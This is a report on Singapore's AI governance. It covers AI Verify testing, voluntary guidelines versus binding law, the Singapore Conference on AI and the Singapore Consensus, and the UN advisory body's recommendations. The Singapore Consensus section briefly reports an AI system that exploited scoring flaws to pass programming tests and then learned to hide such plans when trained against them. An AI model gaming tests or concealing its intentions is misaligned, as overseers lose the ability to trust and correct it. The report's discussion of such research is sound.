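3. The software runs up to three technical tests. For explainability, it works out which inputs affect the model's predictions most. For fairness, it compares errors between groups, such as men and women. For robustness, it alters the data and measures how far accuracy falls. These are black-box tests, so the software looks at what comes out of the model and not at its inner workings.
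4. Staff answer each item on the checklist with "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and need documents to support a "yes". For one of the transparency checks, the evidence is a written policy on what to tell consumers.
5. The software combines the results in a report that the company can show to customers or auditors.

The current checklist has 106 items under 11 principles. Safety has 17 of them and explainability has one.

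AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows what a company's results can look like, using an imaginary firm's tests of a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The summary page states that all three technical tests ran successfully, but this means only that the software finished. The model was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and 26% of the time on altered data. Of 85 checklist items, the firm answered "yes" to 32, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24.

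The fairness test in the sample is also narrower than it sounds. The firm chose the error measures and chose to compare results by gender. It did not compare them by race, although race was also one of the model's eight inputs. Someone who hears only that the company has "done AI Verify" learns almost nothing, because the many warnings, including one that the model may not be robust, are in the full report.

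The toolkit's designers built it for this kind of model. In 2023 it could test supervised learning models, which learn from labelled examples to sort cases or predict a number. It could not test generative AI and did not give models a pass or fail, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023).

The foundation launched a separate tool for generative AI, Project Moonshot, in May 2024. It tests applications built on language models with sets of exam-like questions and automated red-teaming. The Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines, helps companies choose tests for five common risks: made-up or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks, and prompts designed to get round the safeguards. The checklist did not cover generative AI until May 2025.

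A chatbot that gets a perfect score on a safety test may still give harmful answers. Suppose it gives no harmful answers to 300 test questions. If those questions were a random sample of real use, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of questions). A million conversations could then include up to 10,000 harmful ones. Real users also ask things that no tester thought of, and the company may change the model after the test.

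The foundation acknowledges some of these limits. It now accredits AI testing firms for twelve months at a time, but its assessment doesn't cover later changes, continuing monitoring or risks from connections to other companies' systems. Officials writing in Ethos said AI Verify is "by no means a perfect tool" but fills a gap, which seems about right. It helps companies that want to find their own faults and gives buyers something specific to ask for.

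### Voluntary guidance and binding law

Singapore had no general AI law in 2025, when policy researcher Manoj Harjani wrote *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* for Issues in Science and Technology. He thought it unclear whether existing laws and voluntary guidelines were enough. He worried mainly about deliberate misuse, such as an attack that fools a self-driving car or a face-recognition lock, and felt it had received too little attention compared with accidental bias. Such attacks are hard to detect, and attackers won't follow a voluntary code. Harjani also suggested extending existing cybersecurity rules to AI, so his argument doesn't depend on Singapore copying the European Union's AI Act.

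Several binding laws already apply to AI:

- **Personal data and broadcasting.** The government relies on the Personal Data Protection Act and the Broadcasting Act for some AI risks, as MDDI (2025) told parliament.
- **Scams.** Police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act to disrupt scams that involve AI.
- **Elections.** Parliament has passed a law against the misuse of digitally generated or manipulated content showing candidates.
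- **Intimate images.** Threatening to distribute them is a crime whether or not AI produced them.
- **Consumer protection.** The Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act covers false claims about products, "whether or not they are AI-generated", according to Gan, in *Written reply to PQ on introducing clear disclosure requirements or labelling standards*.

The ministry also cites the Workplace Fairness Act, but still called it "upcoming" in July 2026. Cybersecurity rules are also getting stricter. Owners of critical infrastructure must get the highest cybersecurity certificate for the other systems that support their business by the end of 2027, according to *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann. This partly achieves what Harjani wanted, though the certificate isn't specifically about AI.

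The government argues in its defence that it can't foresee every risk in a fast-moving field, and that a premature law might be impractical or impossible to enforce. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong told a panel at Davos in January 2025 that Singapore had an elaborate code of conduct and a "very light touch in terms of regulation", which kept it flexible. Guidelines can also help regulators prepare laws, by letting them see what companies manage to do before anything becomes compulsory.

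This argument is reasonable when the harm is visible and the victim can complain afterwards. It is weaker when the harm is permanent or the victim never learns that AI was involved. The official article in Ethos partly concedes this by distinguishing between dealing with AI's harmful effects and preventing them. Prevention depends mostly on the voluntary frameworks, which have the least influence on companies that don't care.

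MPs have repeatedly asked what would make the government move to binding rules. In May 2026, opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn the agents framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The ministry answered that it would monitor, consult and adjust, but did not say what would prompt the change. In July, Alex Yeo asked what the thresholds for binding rules were, and whether the government would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as employment decisions. MDDI (2026) listed three considerations: how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It made no commitment on oversight. When Cai asked a similar question in August, MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer.

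Those considerations are sensible, but a company couldn't use them to predict when a rule would arrive. The government could name triggers now without passing any law, such as a certain kind of accident or evidence that most firms in a sector were ignoring the guidance. It could revise the triggers as it learned more, so naming them would be compatible with He's advice on humility.

### Ministers' positions in 2026

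Ministers moved towards stronger safeguards during 2026. He Ruimin's own views on these steps are not public.

On 20 May Teo told Reuters that Singapore was talking with technology companies about "nutrition labels" for AI products (Malay Mail, 2026). The labels would show consumers the "right ways" and "not-so-correct ways" to use an application. The scheme might start as voluntary, and the government would see how well the labels worked before deciding what to do next.

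By July the idea had become a "chatbot info card", part of new voluntary guidelines, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display ‘info cards’* (2026). Providers should use the card to explain in plain language what a chatbot can and can't do, how they keep it safe and reliable, how they use data, and where to report problems. Teo compared the card to a medicine label, which is generous, because a laboratory can check the dose in a pill, while much of an info card is the company's description of its own product. Still, a single card is easier to use than information spread over several web pages.

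In October Teo said Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI (CNA, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*, 2026). On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told parliament that the government was developing safeguards and standards for AI agents with industry, regulators and international partners (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). She was replying to Tin Pei Ling, the MP who had moderated He's dialogue on Sentosa in 2024.

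Teo went furthest in September, when she compared AI with civil aviation. Passengers expect to land safely, she said, because of "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations", and AI would need "similar set-ups" in time. She added that AI safeguards still needed more research and testing. Airlines can't opt out of aviation safety rules, so if Teo meant the comparison literally, Singapore will eventually need compulsory rules for at least some AI systems.

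## International safety research and the UN advisory body

He Ruimin has worked on international AI safety and governance mainly through two groups, the experts Singapore invited to its AI conferences and the UN advisory body. His part in organising the first conference is well documented, but there is almost no record of what he argued for in either group.

### Twelve questions in 2023

The Topos Institute, a research institute, and Singapore's government organised the first Singapore Conference on AI, held from 4 to 6 December 2023. According to the institute's account, *SCAI* (2024), He Ruimin co-directed the conference with Wanyi Weng, another senior official, and two people from the institute, who led the discussions. The 42 delegates included professors, officials and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. They cut 170 candidate questions to twelve through debate and indicative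 votes, and wrote a 74-page report in three days.

For each question, the delegates set out their assumptions, the exact wording and some signs of progress. The organisers wanted them to agree on the problems before they argued about solutions. That was sensible because some delegates worried about existential threats and others about social harms, but it also made agreement easier, since a company and its fiercest critic could both accept the questions. One question on MDDI's official list, *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023), is how to ensure that AI is reliable and trustworthy. Another is how to mitigate catastrophic risks and ongoing harms, and the delegates acknowledged in its wording that opinions differ on how severe and likely these are.

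The Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI Question 12*, on safety evaluation, argues that purely technical tests are inadequate because they can't show whether harm increases once people use a system. It calls for evaluators to measure conditions before a system's release and again afterwards. A companion chatbot, for instance, might pass every laboratory test and still make its users lonelier, which nobody would notice without an earlier measurement. The delegates also wanted companies deploying AI to obtain properly tested components and report faults to the developers. They suggested an AI version of the emergency response teams that collect reports of cybersecurity failures.

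The Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023) states in its foreword that the questions do not necessarily represent the views of individual participants or the organisers. According to Topos Institute, four members of the UN advisory body attended the conference and used its report at the body's first meeting in New York later that week. The institute doesn't say whether He, who was also a member of the body, was one of the four.

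### The Singapore Consensus

He Ruimin had a smaller documented role in the second conference, on 26 April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists him as an individual contributor, along with Phua from his ministry. He was not one of the five writing coordinators or a member of the planning committee of eight experts, which included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The committee wrote a draft, more than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on it, and the organisers revised it to keep the points of broad agreement. He may have commented on the draft, but there is no public record of it.

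The Singapore Consensus deals with technical research and leaves out AI policy. It has three main areas:

- **Risk assessment.** Researchers try to measure how likely and how severe a harm is. In an "uplift study", for example, they compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without an AI system. Outside auditors also need ways to examine a model without being able to steal it, and without the developer knowing which tests they will run.
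- **Development.** Engineers specify what a system should do, build it and verify that it does it. The specification can easily go wrong. One AI system found flaws in how its programming work was scored and exploited them to pass the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.
- **Control.** Developers and others monitor systems after release and intervene when something goes wrong. This area also includes research on tracking AI across society and on helping institutions adapt.

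Song and colleagues argue that even competitors gain from sharing some of this work, as Boeing and Airbus do with aviation safety information, because everyone suffers if an accident turns the public against the technology. But they accept that methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share, so cooperation may be hardest on some of the most important tests.

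The contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They agreed on how to organize the field's research topics despite the rivalry between their countries. The result is less useful to a funder with money for only one project, because it groups topics more than it ranks them.

A new edition followed a third meeting, in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention wasn't enough. It also set out urgent research on specific problems, such as cyberattacks and child safety. A companion report on AI agents lists ten principles, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

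He Ruimin is not listed among the contributors to the 2026 edition, though he could still have helped with the meeting. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. This is awkward for an exercise about research priorities, because part of the problem is then getting companies to use what researchers already know.

### Singapore's safety institute and joint tests

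The government designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI safety institute. The centre works with similar institutes abroad, and Singapore takes part in joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as Teo said in *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo* (2026), a speech to a UN panel session.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Teo announced a joint testing report with Japan, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The two countries had assessed large language models, and that month's initiatives aimed partly to make such models more inclusive, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Singapore Launches New AI Safety Initiatives at the 2025 AI Action Summit* (2025).

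Two countries with different languages can learn things together that neither would learn alone. Suppose testers give a model the same dangerous request in English, Japanese and Malay, and it refuses only in English. A regulator who had seen only the English result would think the model was safe. Besides translating the questions, testers need someone who knows the language to judge whether an evasive answer still gives useful help.

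Singapore has also held two rounds of a red-teaming challenge covering several Asia-Pacific languages and cultures. It ran the first round with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems. No public record connects He Ruimin with the joint tests or the challenge.

### The UN advisory body and its members

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the advisory body for twelve months from 26 October 2023 to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. The UN received more than 2,000 nominations and chose 39 members from 33 countries.

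The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates; and a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics. He Ruimin was one of several serving government officials on the body.

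All members of the UN advisory body served in a personal capacity, so what He Ruimin agreed to did not bind Singapore or represent its official position. But the UN listed him under his government titles, and a civil servant is unlikely to campaign against his own minister's policy, so his personal and official roles were probably not fully separate in practice.

The members published an interim report in December 2023, less than two months after they started. It set out five principles, including that AI governance should be inclusive, serve the public interest and rest on international law. They then consulted more than 2,000 people. Their third and last in-person meeting was in Singapore on 28 and 29 May 2024, according to *AI Governance Day*, a record of an event held by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. He spoke at the Sentosa dialogue the next day.

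*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, came out on 19 September 2024. The members call it a "majority consensus" and say that none of them has to endorse every point. He Ruimin has made no known public statement about the report. Two months earlier in Shanghai, he called on policymakers to consult widely, according to Caixin Global's paraphrase. This fits the principle of inclusion but does not show which recommendations he favoured.

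### The countries left out

The members based their case on three gaps in how countries govern AI together, and they documented the gap in representation best. They counted the countries that were party to each of seven international initiatives from outside the UN, such as the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley Park safety summit. Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 were party to none of the seven.

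| UN regional group | Countries | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The UN also publicised that only seven countries were party to all seven initiatives. That figure means less than it seems to, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, so only the G7's seven member countries could have been party to all of them. The count also excludes regional initiatives and the UN's own agreements, so some of the 118 countries had taken part in other international work on AI. Still, the regional pattern is too strong to be explained by the choice of initiatives.

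The second gap is coordination. Separate initiatives could produce incompatible rules, and no UN agency covers the whole subject. The third is implementation, since countries and companies can make promises about AI without doing much to keep them.

### Seven recommendations and no new agency

The advisory body made seven recommendations:

1. **A scientific panel.** Independent experts would report every year on AI's capabilities and risks, publish quarterly digests on its uses for development, and issue extra reports when new risks emerged.
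2. **A policy dialogue.** Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year to compare their approaches. They could also share information about serious AI incidents.
3. **A standards exchange.** Standards bodies and other experts would keep a register of definitions and ways to evaluate AI. The number of AI standards had grown from three in 2018 to 117 by June 2024, without agreed meanings for words such as "fairness" and "safety".
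4. **A capacity development network.** Linked centres would train officials and give researchers access to computing power and data.
5. **A global fund.** It would help to pay for computing, data and testing tools in countries that could not afford them. None of the world's 100 top computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country.
6. **A data framework.** Countries would agree on common principles and model contracts for sharing the data that developers use to train AI.
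7. **An AI office.** A small team in the UN Secretariat would report to the Secretary-General and support the other proposals.

The members had also been asked to consider an international AI agency. They decided that the case for one with powers to monitor and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

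They also doubted the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Nuclear weapons need particular materials, are expensive to build and are hard to hide. AI is spread across companies and states, and turning it into a weapon may be cheap and easy to conceal.

But the members thought an agency might become necessary if developers were about to create systems nobody could control, if people released systems nobody could trace, or if AI showed signs of superintelligence. They also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge.

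This is a weak point in the report. The scientific panel was supposed to watch for such signs, but it would have no power to inspect laboratories and would depend on what companies chose to reveal. The best defence of the members' choice is that governments would very probably have rejected an agency in 2024, and a panel was better than nothing.

### The small-state argument

Minister Teo has argued that small states should have a role. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), she compared AI with air travel. Singapore doesn't make aircraft, but it has to care how Boeing and Airbus make them because millions of people pass through its airport. Similarly, a country that builds no frontier models will still use them and suffer when they fail. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), she said that citizens would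 be on the receiving end of AI "without much say over who shapes its trajectory".

She argued for taking part, endorsing Bengio's remark that every country should be "at the table, not on the menu". She also rejected the idea that a country becomes sovereign by keeping all its AI within its own borders, because most countries would then lose access to the best applications.

Small states also need tests that work for them, and Singapore is working with its Southeast Asian neighbours on safety benchmarks that reflect the region's concerns. They need skills too, because a delegation that can't follow the technical evidence gains little from attending a meeting. In September 2025 Teo announced the Singapore Digital Gateway, which would make the country's frameworks and training materials available abroad (*Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo at the High-Level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting*,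 2025).

The comparison with aviation explains why small states should care, but it exaggerates their influence. Airlines need airports, so a country can enforce safety rules by refusing to let an aircraft land. If a country of six million people bans a chatbot, the developer loses very few customers. Southeast Asian countries would have more influence if they acted together. Good tests would also help a small country choose between products, even if it couldn't make a company change them. At a July 2026 summit in Geneva, Minister Josephine Teo said that countries wanted enough autonomy to decide what to buy, from whom and on what terms (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Response*).

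Singapore is also unusual among small states because it has a safety institute and a $1 billion plan for AI research, which few of the 118 countries could match. For many of them, the more urgent problem is getting any computing power at all. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that lack them, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

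### What became of the recommendations

The UN has carried out the first two recommendations. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in a single resolution, according to Fudan University.

The panel has 40 experts, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. The co-chairs called the report a common baseline for all governments, including those whose countries don't develop AI, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

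Governments discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, Guterres said it was the first AI dialogue to give every country a seat. The next will be in New York in May 2027, though the advisory body wanted two meetings a year.

The other proposals have moved more slowly. By July 2026 more than 20 countries supported a network for building AI skills. Guterres was still preparing to send the General Assembly his recommendations for the global fund. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does some of the work intended for the AI office, but it runs the Dialogue jointly with three other parts of the UN system, according to the UN (2026). There is little sign of the standards exchange or the data framework in the form that the advisory body proposed.

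Critics of universal forums can point out that almost 22 months passed between the final report and the first meeting in Geneva. They can also object that the Dialogue can't bind the United States or China, where the leading laboratories are. In September 2026, technology executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Ressa believes only a multilateral solution can work, but even she asked in an interview with UN News (2026) whether the UN's member states would act.

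Supporters can reply that international bodies don't always need binding powers. The advisory body's example was the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It isn't based on a treaty, but countries that ignore its standards damage their reputations. Countries could put similar pressure on AI developers by agreeing on tests and buying only from companies that pass.

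However, the G7 created the task force, which makes the example less helpful to the UN. It shows that voluntary standards can work when powerful countries want them to. The Dialogue and the panel are well suited to sharing evidence and skills, where speed matters less. Limits on what the leading laboratories may build will probably have to come from their host governments, or from agreements between those governments.

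On 23 November 2026, at the end of the Barbados summit, Guterres called on UN member states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to evaluate and verify its risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. In 2024 the advisory body was not persuaded that the world needed an agency to do such verification. The New York meeting in May 2027 will probably be the only session of the Global Dialogue before his deadline.
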